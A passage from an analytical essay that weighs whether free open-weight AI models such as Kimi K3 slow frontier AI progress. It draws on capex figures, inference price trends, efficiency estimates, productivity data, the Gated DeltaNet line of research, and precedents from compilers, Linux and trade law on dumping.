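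The totals may also hide the shift from training to inference that Achiam described. *Full speed ahead* (Albertson, 2026) reports that Peter DeSantis, a senior vice president at Amazon, expects most computing to be used for inference. Google showed no sign of shrinking its training runs in July, when Pichai told investors that it had begun its "most ambitious pre-training run yet", for Gemini 4. But Google had presumably planned the run long before K3, and might have planned a larger one if there were no open models.

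The figures rule out a large and rapid effect. If a free model of nearly the same quality made the incentive to invest "evaporate", as cloudmagazin wrote, capex would hardly have tripled between 2024 and 2026 while open models improved so quickly. There could still be an effect of a few percent, or none. Because Ball's claim doesn't specify the size of the effect, the figures can't refute it, but they also give it little support.

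### Evidence that could isolate the effect

The most direct evidence would be a lab's training budget as of June and September 2026, with the reasons for any change. Outsiders rarely see such documents. Public companies have to disclose more, although Anthropic's filings may not separate training from other computing costs.

Funding terms would also be useful evidence. If two labs raised money in the same month, and the one that depended heavily on routine work K3 could do got a worse price, that would suggest investors feared substitution. A change in one lab's valuation after K3 is weaker evidence, because interest rates and market sentiment also changed in July.

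Prices are easier to observe. Wing cites estimates that Anthropic's gross margin on access to its models is above 80 percent, while companies that host open models keep 40 to 45 percent. If K3 put pressure on the larger margin, prices should have fallen for closed models that compete with it, and fallen less for models that do jobs it can't. Wing predicted that hosts would offer K3 for under $10 per million output tokens within 30 days of the weights' release. But most hosts at first matched Moonshot's price, which was more than three times the price of K3's predecessor.

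Usage figures alone leave a wide range of estimates for how much revenue closed labs lost to open-weight models. Wing reports that open-weight models handled 29 percent of tokens but received less than 4 percent of spending on a gateway that the web company Vercel runs to give developers access to many models. If none of that work would have gone to closed models at their higher prices, closed labs lost nothing. If all of it would have, at the average closed price, their revenue on the gateway would have been about 41 percent higher (29 ÷ 71). Narrowing the range would require following individual customers to see what they stopped buying.

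Two strong Chinese models released in November 2026 offer a better comparison than either R1 or K3. Moonshot posted the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in the middle of the month without releasing its weights. If American labs cut prices or lost customers after the first release but not the second, open weights would be a likelier cause than Chinese competition in general. This evidence would still be suggestive at best, because there are only two models and they also differ in quality and price.

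### Whether developers can keep giving frontier models away

The same two releases are also relevant to the lobbyists' claim to Ball that frontier models given away for free need public money. If the lobbyists were right, we should expect companies like Moonshot to eventually stop releasing weights or seek government funding.

Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro on 23 October, three months after K3, and published the weights twelve days later. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Raschka reports that K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on an Artificial Analysis index on 3 December. Moonshot therefore gave away a second very strong model even though it had seen that outside companies could host K3 and compete for its customers.

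Alibaba's decision probably isn't a retreat. Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026) reports that the company claims performance close to that of OpenAI and Anthropic. Alibaba had also kept earlier Max models closed, while releasing the weights of many smaller Qwen models. Google similarly keeps Gemini for paying customers and its own products, while its small open Gemma models have had more than 900 million downloads. Giving away a model below the frontier costs such companies little, and it may bring developers to their cloud services.

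Meta is a more worrying precedent for supporters of open weights. Quartz estimates that Mark Zuckerberg spent around $100 billion trying to make Llama an open alternative to the closed labs' models. Meta now sells access to its newer model, Muse Spark. If a company with Meta's advertising profits found a free frontier model hard to justify, a startup might find it even harder.

But Moonshot's costs are much lower. Wing reports that Moonshot's annualised revenue doubled to about $200 million in roughly six weeks in the spring of 2026. Z.ai spent about that much on research computing in a year, not counting salaries and the cost of serving customers. Moonshot probably still needs investors, and so far it has them. Its valuation rose from $2.5 billion in early 2024 to $20 billion in May 2026. DeepSeek has reached $1 billion in revenue, according to Parekh.

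Private money has therefore paid for open models close to the frontier through November 2026, contrary to what the lobbyists told Ball. It is less certain that it will pay for one at the frontier, because these companies have relied partly on methods that closed labs worked out first. A listing in Hong Kong would test this, since Moonshot's new shareholders may ask why other companies can earn money from its best model.

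## Cheaper and wider use as the measure

For Chilson and the other critics who judge AI by its use, AI accelerates when a given capability gets cheaper and more people use it. Even a sharp fall in capex might not have troubled them. Falling cost and rising use need separate tests because either can happen without the other.

### How fast a fixed capability gets cheaper

Researchers estimate efficiency gains in training in two main ways. Some choose a test score, find the model that reached it with the least computation at each date, and fit a line through those models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* takes this approach. Others fit a statistical model to the computation, scores and release dates of many models, as Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson did for 809 language models in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large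 Language Model Development?* (2026). Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares estimates of both kinds and adds its author's best guess.

For inference, researchers calculate the price of running a model on a test by multiplying the number of tokens it used by the price per token. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) did this for tests of science, mathematics and software engineering, with prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They kept only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price, then estimated how fast the price of a given score fell. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* tracks the hardware used for both training and inference.

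| What gets cheaper | Source | Times cheaper after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Training, published estimates | Epoch AI | 1.1 to 300 |
| Training, best guess | Epoch AI | 10 (80 percent range 2 to 50) |
| Training, cheapest model at each score | MIRI | about 60 |
| Training, methods all developers share | Mertens and colleagues | about 3.5 (7.5 over some 20 months) |
| Inference, price of a given score | Gundlach and colleagues | 5 to 10 |
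| Inference, better methods only | Gundlach and colleagues | about 3 |
| Chips, performance per dollar | Epoch AI | about 1.5 |

Epoch AI's best guess is that a model that needed $100 million of training computation would need $10 million a year later, with a range of $2 million to $50 million. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a narrower range, a two- to sixfold reduction a year, but that comes from a 2024 study.

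The training estimates disagree so widely because labs rarely publish how much computation they used, tests become too easy within a few years, and nobody outside the labs has good data on post-training. The estimates also depend on which models researchers count, because a lab can train a small model on a larger model's outputs. DistilBERT, which was trained this way, kept 97 percent of the original BERT's capabilities with 3 percent of the training computation, but that figure doesn't include the computation used to train BERT.

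The inference estimates rest on better data because prices are public, but a falling price can reflect a smaller margin instead of better methods. To separate the two, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, which many hosts sell at close to cost, and then divided out hardware improvements. This left the threefold gain from better methods.

How fast prices fall also depends on how hard the task is. The price of a given science score fell 31-fold a year for the models with the highest scores, but only 1.7-fold for those with the lowest. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025 a model needed about 43 million output tokens to get roughly 27 percent of them right, and in December a newer model needed about 5 million. Each of the newer model's tokens cost more,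 so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or roughly fivefold a year.

By any of these figures, the cost of a fixed capability is falling fast, but the cause differs from that of frontier progress. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 percent of the best models' performance to the amount of training computation. The effect of better methods appears mainly in less capable models. The computation needed to reach one low score fell 50-fold among major developers, and almost 8,000-fold with small developers included.

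### Where capability ends and efficiency begins

All these estimates assume that researchers can tell a cheaper model from a better one. Suppose a new coding model costs as much to run as the old one but makes half as many mistakes. Most customers would call it more capable, but a customer who used to pay for two attempts at every job and now needs only one would call it cheaper.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) defines capability as the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency as the useful output from each unit of computation on tasks it can already do. Doing the same task better therefore counts as a gain in efficiency, even if an AI becomes better than any human at choosing research directions. Tadepalli contrasts this with earlier definitions by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who count better work as capability and reserve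 efficiency for reaching the same level with less computation.

Under Tadepalli's definitions, much of what Ball calls development is an efficiency gain. The choice isn't arbitrary, because it serves a model of when AI research could speed itself up without more chips or staff. In that model, research output *R* has two ceilings:

R ≤ L + X

R ≤ L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

*L* is the number of human researchers, *X* is the AI labour available (measured in equivalent researchers), α is the share of tasks AI can do, and σ measures how easily one task can substitute for another. Tadepalli sets σ at 0.61. At that value, a lab with 1,000 researchers whose AI can do half the tasks can't exceed the output of about 5,900 researchers, however cheap the AI becomes, because people still have to do the other half. But if the lab can afford AI labour equivalent to only another 1,000 researchers, its output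 can't exceed that of 2,000, however many tasks the AI can do.

A self-sustaining speed-up needs both ceilings to rise fast enough. In Tadepalli's simulations, efficiency was the tighter constraint 80 percent of the time, and Tadepalli suggests that regulators who want to slow frontier AI could target efficiency first. If Tadepalli is right, making AI cheaper to run is acceleration even by Ball's standard. However, the model leaves out the computation labs need for experiments, and its estimate of efficiency growth is shaky because it combines four earlier estimates that range from 9 percent growth a year to more than a tripling.

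### Who gains when the cost falls

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) distinguishes two effects of falling training costs. The access effect is that more developers can afford to reach a given level of capability. The performance effect is that every developer, including the richest, can reach a higher level on its existing budget. *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* (Heim and Pilz) illustrates the access effect with the cost of training an image-recognition program to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test, which fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

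To illustrate both effects, suppose a model's score rises by 10 points whenever a lab's budget, multiplied by its training efficiency, grows tenfold. Suppose also that training becomes ten times as efficient.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Score of a lab that spends $1 billion | 90 | 100 |
| Score of a lab that spends $1 million | 60 | 70 |
| Cost of a score of 90 | $1 billion | $100 million |

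A score of 90 now costs a tenth as much, which is the access effect. Each lab's score also rose by 10 points, which is the performance effect, so the rich lab is still 30 points ahead.

If efficiency keeps rising tenfold a year, the small lab reaches 90 after three years. It takes seven and a half years if efficiency rises 2.5-fold a year, which is the weighted average of the four estimates that Tadepalli combines. Heim and Pilz care about this delay because it gives governments time to prepare before a dangerous capability spreads. Meanwhile, the cost of frontier training runs is rising 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. If the rich lab's budget grew at that rate and efficiency rose tenfold a year, the rich lab would score about 136 by the time the small lab scored 90.

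An open-weight release removes most of the delay in access. When Moonshot posted K3's weights, any company with enough accelerators could run a model it could not have afforded to train. Open weights therefore bring the full access effect early, though the performance effect still goes to whoever trains models.

The 30-point lead in the example depends partly on the scale used to measure it. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a frontier lab that increases its training budget exponentially with a "meek" developer whose budget never grows. Both benefit from better chips and methods. The gap between them eventually closes on any measure with a maximum, such as the percentage of questions a model gets right, because both approach that maximum. It generally lasts or widens on measures without one.

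The exception is a measure that rises extremely slowly. Suppose the leader's effective computation grows as *b^t* and the follower's as *a^t*, where *b* > *a* > 1. On a logarithmic scale, the gap is *t*(log *b* − log *a*), which grows every year. Taking the logarithm again leaves a constant gap of log(log *b* / log *a*). For an unbounded measure with reasonably regular growth, the gap therefore closes only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computation, and few measures that people care about grow that slowly.

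The same two models can produce both results. Suppose each model has a fixed chance of failing at each step of a task, and the leader's chance is always half the follower's.

| | Leader now | Follower now | Leader later | Follower later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of failing at a step | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.01% | 0.02% |
| Success rate on a 10-step task | 99.0% | 98.0% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Steps completed with 50 percent success | 693 | 346 | 6,931 | 3,465 |

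The leader's advantage on the ten-step task shrinks from one percentage point to a tenth of a point. But its advantage in the longest task a model can finish half the time grows from about 350 steps to about 3,500.

The right measure depends on what the user needs. Fogelson and colleagues point to chess, where a cheap phone can now beat the world champion. A stronger program is no use to someone who only wants to beat people, but it helps in tournaments against other programs. Similarly, a company that uses AI to sort invoices will soon see little difference between a frontier model and a cheaper one that trails it, while a laboratory that wants AI to run a year-long research project alone will see a large difference. Even on a measure with a maximum score, the gap first widens and may take a long time to close.

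This result complicates Ball's argument about investment. A lab that earns its money from bounded tasks will lose its advantage as chips and methods improve, even if nobody publishes weights. Open-weight models only make this happen sooner. The lasting reason to invest in the frontier is work where more capability always helps. For that work, a free model several months behind is a weaker substitute.

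### From a cheap model to a productive firm

Diffusion has several stages, and a model can stall at any of them. A model is available if people can obtain it, affordable if a finished task costs them less than it is worth to them, adopted if they use it regularly, and productive if they get more done in an hour than they did without it. K3 is available worldwide, but a small hospital might be unable to afford to run it privately, or might rent it cheaply without changing how anyone works.

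Affordability has improved most clearly. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) gives the cost of running AI agents on data-analysis tasks at October 2026 prices. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, cost $8.46 per task, and a GLM model from Z.ai cost at most $0.055. A company with 10,000 such tasks a month would pay $84,600 for GPT-6 Astra or at most $550 for the GLM model, though the cheaper model saves money only on the tasks it gets right.

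In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), Carollo, Crane and two colleagues at the US Federal Reserve find that consumers and firms are adopting AI rapidly, but most firms use it little or not at all. They finished most of their analysis in June, just before K3.

The Harvard economist Jason Furman, who once chaired the US president's Council of Economic Advisers, gave a similar picture in July. 冯 (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, reports that Furman divides firms into three groups. Some have become less productive for now, because they pay people to work out how to use AI but haven't yet benefited from it. Most haven't begun to use it at scale. Perhaps 10 percent have worked out how to use it and are getting a lot more done. Furman added that even if existing models never improved again, people could get more from them, because they now use only a small part of what the models can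 do. This strongly supports the rival definition, since it implies that wider and better use could raise output for years without any frontier progress.

So far, the gain in output is small. In July, Furman thought AI might have added a total of about half a percentage point to American productivity since 2019. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, published in November, Furman (2026) called the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large". Carollo and colleagues also find a small effect, and think the recent pickup in productivity probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI.

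Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports a bolder reading of the same statistics, that productivity growth doubled in 2025 because firms are moving up a J-curve. On this curve, productivity dips while firms learn to use a technology and climbs once they have learned. But *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the apparent boom disappears after adjusting for how intensively firms were using their workers and equipment. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told 冯 that growth in 2024 and 2025 did not come from getting more out of the same workers and equipment, and that 2026 looked worse.

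The sceptics have the stronger case for the period up to mid-2026. If only a tenth of firms have learned to use AI well, a large national effect would be surprising. But national statistics miss some benefits, such as free medical information or an hour saved on a tax return at home, so productivity figures probably understate the total benefit.

Furman forecasts that annual productivity growth will rise from about 1.5 percent to about 2.5 percent, rather than to the 10 percent some people in Silicon Valley expect. After ten years, the extra percentage point would make an hour's work about 10 percent more productive than it would otherwise have been.

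Capex adds surprisingly little to output in the meantime. In a simulation with the Federal Reserve's economic model, Furman estimated that building data centres had raised US GDP by only about 0.3 percent, because most of the money goes on imports. The related rise in share prices brought the total to about 0.6 percent. With the economy already near full employment, the extra demand also pushes up interest rates, which discourages other investment such as housing. These figures exclude anything people produce with the AI, which is how the buildout would have to make the country much richer.

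### Why diffusion is slow

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues from history that countries pull ahead economically by spreading a general-purpose technology, one with uses in almost every industry, rather than by dominating the newest industry. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economy by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts across its factories. Ding attributes this largely to American colleges and professional bodies, which trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers who could apply the new methods wherever they worked.

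Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, apply a similar argument to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing new methods, developing products, and the slower process in which people and organisations change how they work. Their main precedent is the electric motor. Factory owners gained little when they replaced a steam engine with one big motor. The large gains came roughly forty years after the first power stations, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowest where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine.

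AI needn't take forty years, as electrification did. A company can start using a model right away, without rewiring a building, and people have taken up chatbots much faster than employers took up electric motors. AI does resemble electrification in the reorganisation that follows adoption, and Furman's three groups of firms fit that pattern well. Ding's cases compare whole countries over decades, so they are better evidence that diffusion matters than of how fast AI will spread.

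This theory gives only limited support to the case for open weights. If firms are slow because they lack skills and have to redesign their work, a lower price won't help many of them. A firm that hasn't worked out how to use a $20 subscription won't gain much from a free model. Open weights help most where a closed service can't meet a firm's needs, such as when a firm must keep its data on site or a manufacturer may need to retrain the model on its own designs. How much open-weight models speed up diffusion beyond what cheap closed models would achieve depends on how many firms have such needs, which has to be measured.

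### What wider use can't replace

Capability has to be developed before it can spread. Many of the cheap models people use today are derived from expensive ones, as DistilBERT was. Epoch AI estimates that training on a stronger model's outputs can reduce the computation a developer needs by several times, and the results can be very good. People who compared the answers of GPT-5 and the much smaller GPT-5-mini preferred GPT-5 only about 56 percent of the time. But very small models can lose much of the stronger model's ability. DeepSeek's R1 scored 79.8 percent on a mathematics competition, while a 32-billion-parameter model trained on its outputs scored 72.6 percent and a 1.5-billion-parameter one scored 28.9 percent. If frontier models stopped improving, small models would approach their level and then have no better models to train on.

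Better methods might not keep progress going by themselves either, since many of them help mainly in large runs. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability would reach a ceiling if labs stopped adding training computation, however many methods researchers invented. They also offer a more hopeful explanation of the evidence, which is that researchers may have favoured methods that suit huge runs because they expected huge runs. With fixed budgets, researchers might find methods that suit small ones.

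The rival definition can still describe the next few years despite both points, because the unused capability Furman describes is large enough for firms to draw on for a long time. But diffusion can't be the only measure over decades.

A more practical objection is that cheaper tokens don't always make a task cheaper. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) finds that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, but models now use many more tokens. The consultancy Gartner (2026) estimates that an AI agent needs 5 to 30 times as many tokens per task as an ordinary chatbot. If the price per token falls to a tenth but a task takes 30 times as many tokens, the task costs three times as much.

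*The Reasoning Tax* (2026) finds that the hidden reasoning buyers pay for typically makes up about 95 percent of the cost of a reasoning model's output. This makes list prices an even less reliable guide to actual cost. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) cites a study by Chen and colleagues in which the model with the lower list price cost more in about a third of 336 comparisons.

The estimates of five- to tenfold cheaper inference already allow for this, since Gundlach and colleagues measured the price of running a whole test rather than the price per token. But they also found that running the newest frontier models was getting 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, so someone who says AI is getting cheaper needs to specify whether they mean existing capability or the newest models. Together, the two trends help explain why closed labs can lose routine work to cheap models and still raise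 their revenue.

The most serious objection to this measure is that some problems need a capability that doesn't exist yet. If a model can't design a working drug for a disease, a million copies of it won't design one either, unless the task can be solved by making many attempts. A discovery also has to be made only once. After a frontier model finds a mathematical proof or a vaccine, people need the proof or the vaccine, but very few of them need access to the model.

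For this kind of work, frontier progress is the better measure, and wide access to older models is a poor substitute. But most work, such as teaching, accounting and programming, has to be done again every day, and a discovery made elsewhere doesn't get it done. Sweet (2026), in *Who’ll win AI race?*, reports Furman's view that being first will probably matter only in some areas. Security may be one of them, since defenders need to find weaknesses before attackers with slightly worse models do.

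### From open research back to the frontier

So far, capability has moved outward from the frontier, but methods also move toward it, as one line of research on memory illustrates.

Most language models use attention, a mechanism that lets each new token draw on all the earlier ones. The model has to store a record of every token, so long texts take up a lot of memory and slow the model down. Linear attention replaces the growing record with one of fixed size. This takes much less memory and time, but as the record fills up, new information interferes with the old.

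In December 2024 Songlin Yang of MIT, with Jan Kautz and Ali Hatamizadeh of Nvidia, published a method called Gated DeltaNet that manages this memory better. For each token, the model updates its memory *S* as follows:

Sₜ = αₜ Sₜ₋₁ (I − βₜ kₜ kₜᵀ) + βₜ vₜ kₜᵀ

The key *k* works like an address, and *v* is the value to store there. *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves the memory unchanged. The number α, between 0 and 1, fades everything in the memory, and β sets how much of the old value at that address the model replaces. If the memory holds 10 at an address, the new value is 4, α is 0.9 and β is 0.5, the old value first fades to 9. The model then keeps half of that, 4.5, and adds half of the new value, 2, to get 6.5. With β at 1, the model would replace the old value completely and store 4.

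Both parts came from earlier published work. The fading resembles a mechanism in Mamba2, a model design from 2024, and the replacement comes from the DeltaNet line of research. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh found that the two work better together.

Chinese labs soon built on the method. Alibaba used Gated DeltaNet in Qwen3-Next in September 2025. A month later, Moonshot published Kimi Linear, an experimental open-weight model with 48 billion parameters. Its main component, Kimi Delta Attention, gives each channel of the memory its own rate of fading instead of using a single α for all of them. One layer of ordinary attention follows every three of these layers. In a paper Yang co-wrote, Moonshot reported that the design cut the memory for stored tokens by up to 75 percent and produced text up to six times as fast for million-token inputs.

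Anyone at a closed lab can read these papers and examine the models. Epoch AI points out that labs with more computing power can copy those with less, especially when the models are open, and that researchers move between the two. Closed labs rarely describe their designs, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them uses Kimi Delta Attention or something similar.

The episode supports open research more directly than open weights. Alibaba and Moonshot needed the Gated DeltaNet paper and its code, not a finished frontier model. One of the companies behind the paper was Nvidia, which earns its money from other companies' capex. A closed lab could publish its methods and keep its weights private, as Google did with the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Open weights also give others a working model to test and modify, which makes a published method easier to trust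 and improve.

By the earlier estimate, effective computation at the frontier grows about elevenfold a year. If open development gave every frontier lab one method a year that it wouldn't otherwise have had, and that method made training 25 percent more efficient, the gain would be worth a little over a month of progress. By this rough calculation, it would offset a slowdown of about 9 percent from lost investment. The benefit would be smaller if the closed labs would have found the same method themselves a few months later, as they might have. But a shared improvement of this size is not far-fetched, and it is enough to cancel the modest slowdown that Ball's argument most plausibly supports.

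## Compilers, Linux and medicines as analogies

Both sides also argued from precedent. Supporters of open weights pointed to free software, which has existed alongside enormous investment in computing for decades. Haseeb Qureshi, a technology investor, compared free frontier models to goods sold below cost and to cheap copies of medicines that discourage research into new ones. These precedents support different conclusions mainly because the products have different costs.

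Training is a fixed cost that stays the same however much a company sells, while the cost of inference grows with each sale. Stratechery points out that free weights save a company the research costs but not the cost of inference.

### Compilers

A processor can carry out only very simple instructions, such as copying a number from memory or adding two numbers, and it reads them as binary digits. A compiler is a program that turns code people can write into those instructions. If a programmer writes "total = price * quantity", the compiler produces instructions to fetch the price, fetch the quantity, multiply them and store the result. An optimising compiler can also make the program faster, for example by moving a calculation out of a loop if the result never changes. AI software has the same layers, with readable Python at the top and code for the chips at the bottom, as maderix explains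 in *Do AI Agents Make ML Compilers Obsolete?*

In the compiler analogy, a request in plain English corresponds to the programmer's code, the AI model to the compiler, and the finished work to the machine's instructions. If the analogy holds, a tool can speed up computing as a whole without making the fastest machines much faster, and it can keep improving even if companies give it away.

A team at IBM led by John Backus delivered the FORTRAN compiler in 1957. Before then, most programmers wrote instructions for a particular machine more or less one at a time. FORTRAN let scientists and engineers write programs without first learning those instructions. In a paper that year, the team described a programmer who took a one-day course and then wrote a job in four hours, using 47 FORTRAN statements. The compiler turned them into about 1,000 machine instructions in six minutes. The programmer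 estimated that coding the job by hand would have taken three days and that the result would not have run noticeably faster. The team chose this example itself, but a 1958 survey of 26 sites with the IBM 704 computer found that over half used FORTRAN for more than half of their problems.

IBM didn't charge separately for FORTRAN. It made its money by renting out computers, and customers who could write more programs needed more computing.

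Other companies later sold compilers as products, and free compilers took most of that business away. Richard Stallman, who wanted to build a complete operating system that anyone could copy and change, released the GNU C compiler (GCC) in 1987. When Sun Microsystems began charging separately for its own C compiler in the early 1990s, many of its customers installed GCC instead. LLVM, a set of compiler parts, began as a research project at the University of Illinois in 2000. Its licence lets companies build closed-source products from it, and many have. Intel, which had long sold its own respected compiler, announced in 2021 that it was moving to LLVM. Companies now sell compilers mostly for specialised work, such as software for cars and medical devices, where customers want a supplier to certify the tool.

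So free compilers did to margins roughly what Ball expects open-weight models to do, yet compilers kept improving. Companies that need good compilers to sell something else now fund the work. Apple hired LLVM's main author in 2005, and Google, Intel, AMD, Arm and Nvidia all pay staff to work on it. In 2021, OpenAI released its own open-source compiler, Triton, which helps programmers write fast code for AI chips.

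Costa, Castes and colleagues (2026) note in *AI as a Compiler* that the part of a compiler that produces instructions for a particular chip is costly to build and update. They investigate whether language models could replace that part of Triton. According to maderix, the industry has just spent billions more on compilers for machine learning.

### Proebsting's law

Optimising compilers have added surprisingly little to the speed of computers. The computer scientist Todd Proebsting observed in 1998 that compiler advances double the speed of typical programs only once every 18 years. Scott, in *On Proebsting's Law*, contrasts this with Moore's law, by which chip capacity doubles every 18 to 24 months.

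Proebsting's estimate assumes that a program runs four times as fast when the compiler's optimisations are switched on, and that researchers needed 36 years to develop those optimisations. Compiler research would then double a program's speed every 18 years, a gain of about 4 percent a year. Our World in Data reports that computing capacity doubled every 1.5 years from 1975 to 2009, or about 59 percent a year. At these rates, over 18 years, better compilers would make a program twice as fast, and better hardware would make it about 4,000 times as fast.

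This measure makes compilers look almost irrelevant because it counts only the running time of a program that someone has already written. Suppose the job in the FORTRAN paper took an hour to run. Writing the program by hand would have taken three eight-hour days, so the whole job would have taken 25 hours. With FORTRAN it would have taken five on the same machine. Proebsting similarly suggested that researchers might achieve more by working on programmers' productivity than on optimisation, according to zeux (2022) in *On Proebsting's Law*.

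This is good evidence for Chilson's view that speed of use should count as well as speed of development. It is weaker evidence against Ball, because the frontier that needed the most capital was hardware, not compilers. Hardware companies paid for each new generation out of sales of the last. Compilers are a complement to hardware, meaning that a better or cheaper compiler makes the hardware more valuable, so free compilers helped to fund new hardware.

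Open-weight models likewise complement accelerators, which fits Jang's expectation that total capex will grow. But they also substitute for closed models, whose progress worried Ball. The precedent would resolve Ball's concern only if sellers of chips and computing paid for frontier models as they now pay for compilers.

Compilers and K3 also differ in cost per use. A compiler usually runs for seconds or minutes on a machine the programmer already has, while every answer from K3 takes up time on accelerators that other people want to use.

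### Programming languages

In *Open-source communism*, the blogger continuouswritting answered Ball with a closely related comparison, likening a model's weights to the code behind a programming language. Meta, Google and Microsoft have each developed languages, and none of the three struggled to find the money for it. Google gives away Dart because its value to Google lies in what developers build with it. China can use C and TypeScript, and nobody thinks this threatens American companies.

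These companies, however, pay for languages out of profits from advertising, software and cloud services, and a language costs far less than a frontier model. OpenAI and Anthropic have no comparable older business, so Google's funding of Dart is weak evidence that they could easily fund a model they couldn't charge much for.

The post ends with a bet that as the gap between models narrows, customers will care less about raw intelligence and more about tools and integrations. That may well happen, and American labs may benefit. But if customers stop paying for raw intelligence, a lab has less reason to spend billions of dollars on increasing it. The shift could therefore benefit OpenAI's shareholders while slowing progress at the frontier.

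### Linux and other free software

Linux was the most popular precedent. Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for work on neural networks, answered Ball with a list of free software. Aran Nayebi, who researches machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, cited PyTorch and JAX, the free programming tools researchers use to build most AI models, and argued that when one layer of technology becomes free, investment moves elsewhere. A week after Ball's post, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter whose signatories included Nvidia, Google and OpenAI itself, began with the example of early open-source programmers, who had challenged a belief that software would advance only if companies kept tight control of their code.

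In this analogy, an open-weight model is like Linux, and the closed labs are like the companies that sold operating systems. The precedent would show that a free product can match paid ones without ending progress or investment.

In *The Arguments Against Open Source AI are Very Bad*, Bedor (2026) explains why companies help write software they can't sell. Programs are built in layers. A company like Uber needs web servers and data tools, but customers don't choose Uber for its web server. Companies therefore share the work on the lower layers and compete on the upper ones. Bedor thinks the frontier labs very much want models not to become a shared layer, but leaves open whether models will become one.

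The early history is less favourable to the analogy than the letter implies. Kelkar (2026), in *The open-weight AI movement can learn a lot from the history*, points out that sharing source code was normal for the first four decades of digital computing, because customers bought the hardware and often wrote the programs themselves. Programmers at AT&T's Bell Labs created Unix, on which Linus Torvalds later modelled Linux. AT&T did not know what to do with Unix and licensed it to universities for $150 to $800. The design that made Linux possible thus came from a telephone monopoly's laboratory, which is closer to Schumpeter's account of innovation than to LeCun's.

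Linux nevertheless went well beyond imitation. Since November 2017, every machine on the Top500 list of the world's fastest supercomputers has run it. Volunteers do little of the work. A 2017 Linux Foundation report found that unpaid developers had contributed only about 8 percent of recent changes to the kernel, the core of the system, and that Intel was the largest contributor.

Linux did hurt some sellers. Sun, which sold computers with its own version of Unix, lost customers to cheap machines running Linux, and Oracle bought it in 2010. Sun had done important research, and its decline is the kind of loss Ball fears. But the rest of the industry had plenty of money and other reasons to improve operating systems.

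David Manheim, who works on risks from advanced AI, replied to Nayebi that frontier models need capital on a scale that free software doesn't. But the totals are comparable. In 2008 the Linux Foundation estimated that rewriting Fedora 9, a typical collection of Linux software, from scratch would cost $10.8 billion. OpenAI spent about half that, $5 billion, on research computing in 2024.

The way frontier training has to be funded supports Manheim's argument. A volunteer can fix one fault in Linux in an evening, and the fix is useful by itself. Thousands of people and firms can each contribute a little, and their work accumulates for decades. But a frontier training run is a single large purchase, and the next model needs another. Linux is a better precedent for research methods such as Gated DeltaNet, which people can improve piece by piece, than for the weights of K3.

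Nayebi's point about investment is also incomplete, because money that moves from models to the applications people build with them leaves the frontier, though AI as a whole may benefit. PyTorch and JAX aren't a test of this, since Meta and Google developed them to support their own AI work and never depended on selling them.

Closed labs are safer from free competitors than Sun was because every use of a model costs money. Copying software costs almost nothing, so a free program of equal quality can push the price of a paid one towards zero. Hosts of a free model still have to pay to run it, so a lab with lower running costs keeps a margin, like the cheapest supplier in Thompson's example. In *Open-Weight Déjà Vu*, peteridah compares weights to an engine's blueprint. A carmaker with a free blueprint still has to pay for the factory, the steel and the fuel.

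### Dumping

Qureshi thought giving away frontier weights resembled dumping, which means selling goods abroad below cost, and described dumping as illegal. Scott Galloway, a marketing professor at New York University whose podcast Bedor quotes, similarly argued that China had used low prices to take over the markets for solar panels, steel, electric cars and batteries, and was now doing the same with AI. If the analogy holds, a free model is a way to remove rivals, after which customers pay more or progress stops.

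Trade law defines dumping differently. Under the World Trade Organization's *Anti-Dumping Agreement*, a company dumps a product when its export price is below the comparable price in its home market. A steelmaker that charges $500 a tonne at home and $400 abroad is dumping, even if the steel costs only $300 to make. Anyone can download K3 for free in Beijing or San Francisco, so its export price is no lower than its home price.

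The WTO notes that the agreement also provides other methods when a product has no domestic sales to compare. Investigators can also disregard home sales that stay below cost for a long time. They may then calculate a normal price from the cost of production plus overheads and a reasonable profit. Any free product would fall below that price, so by this standard Google would be dumping its free Gemma models abroad.

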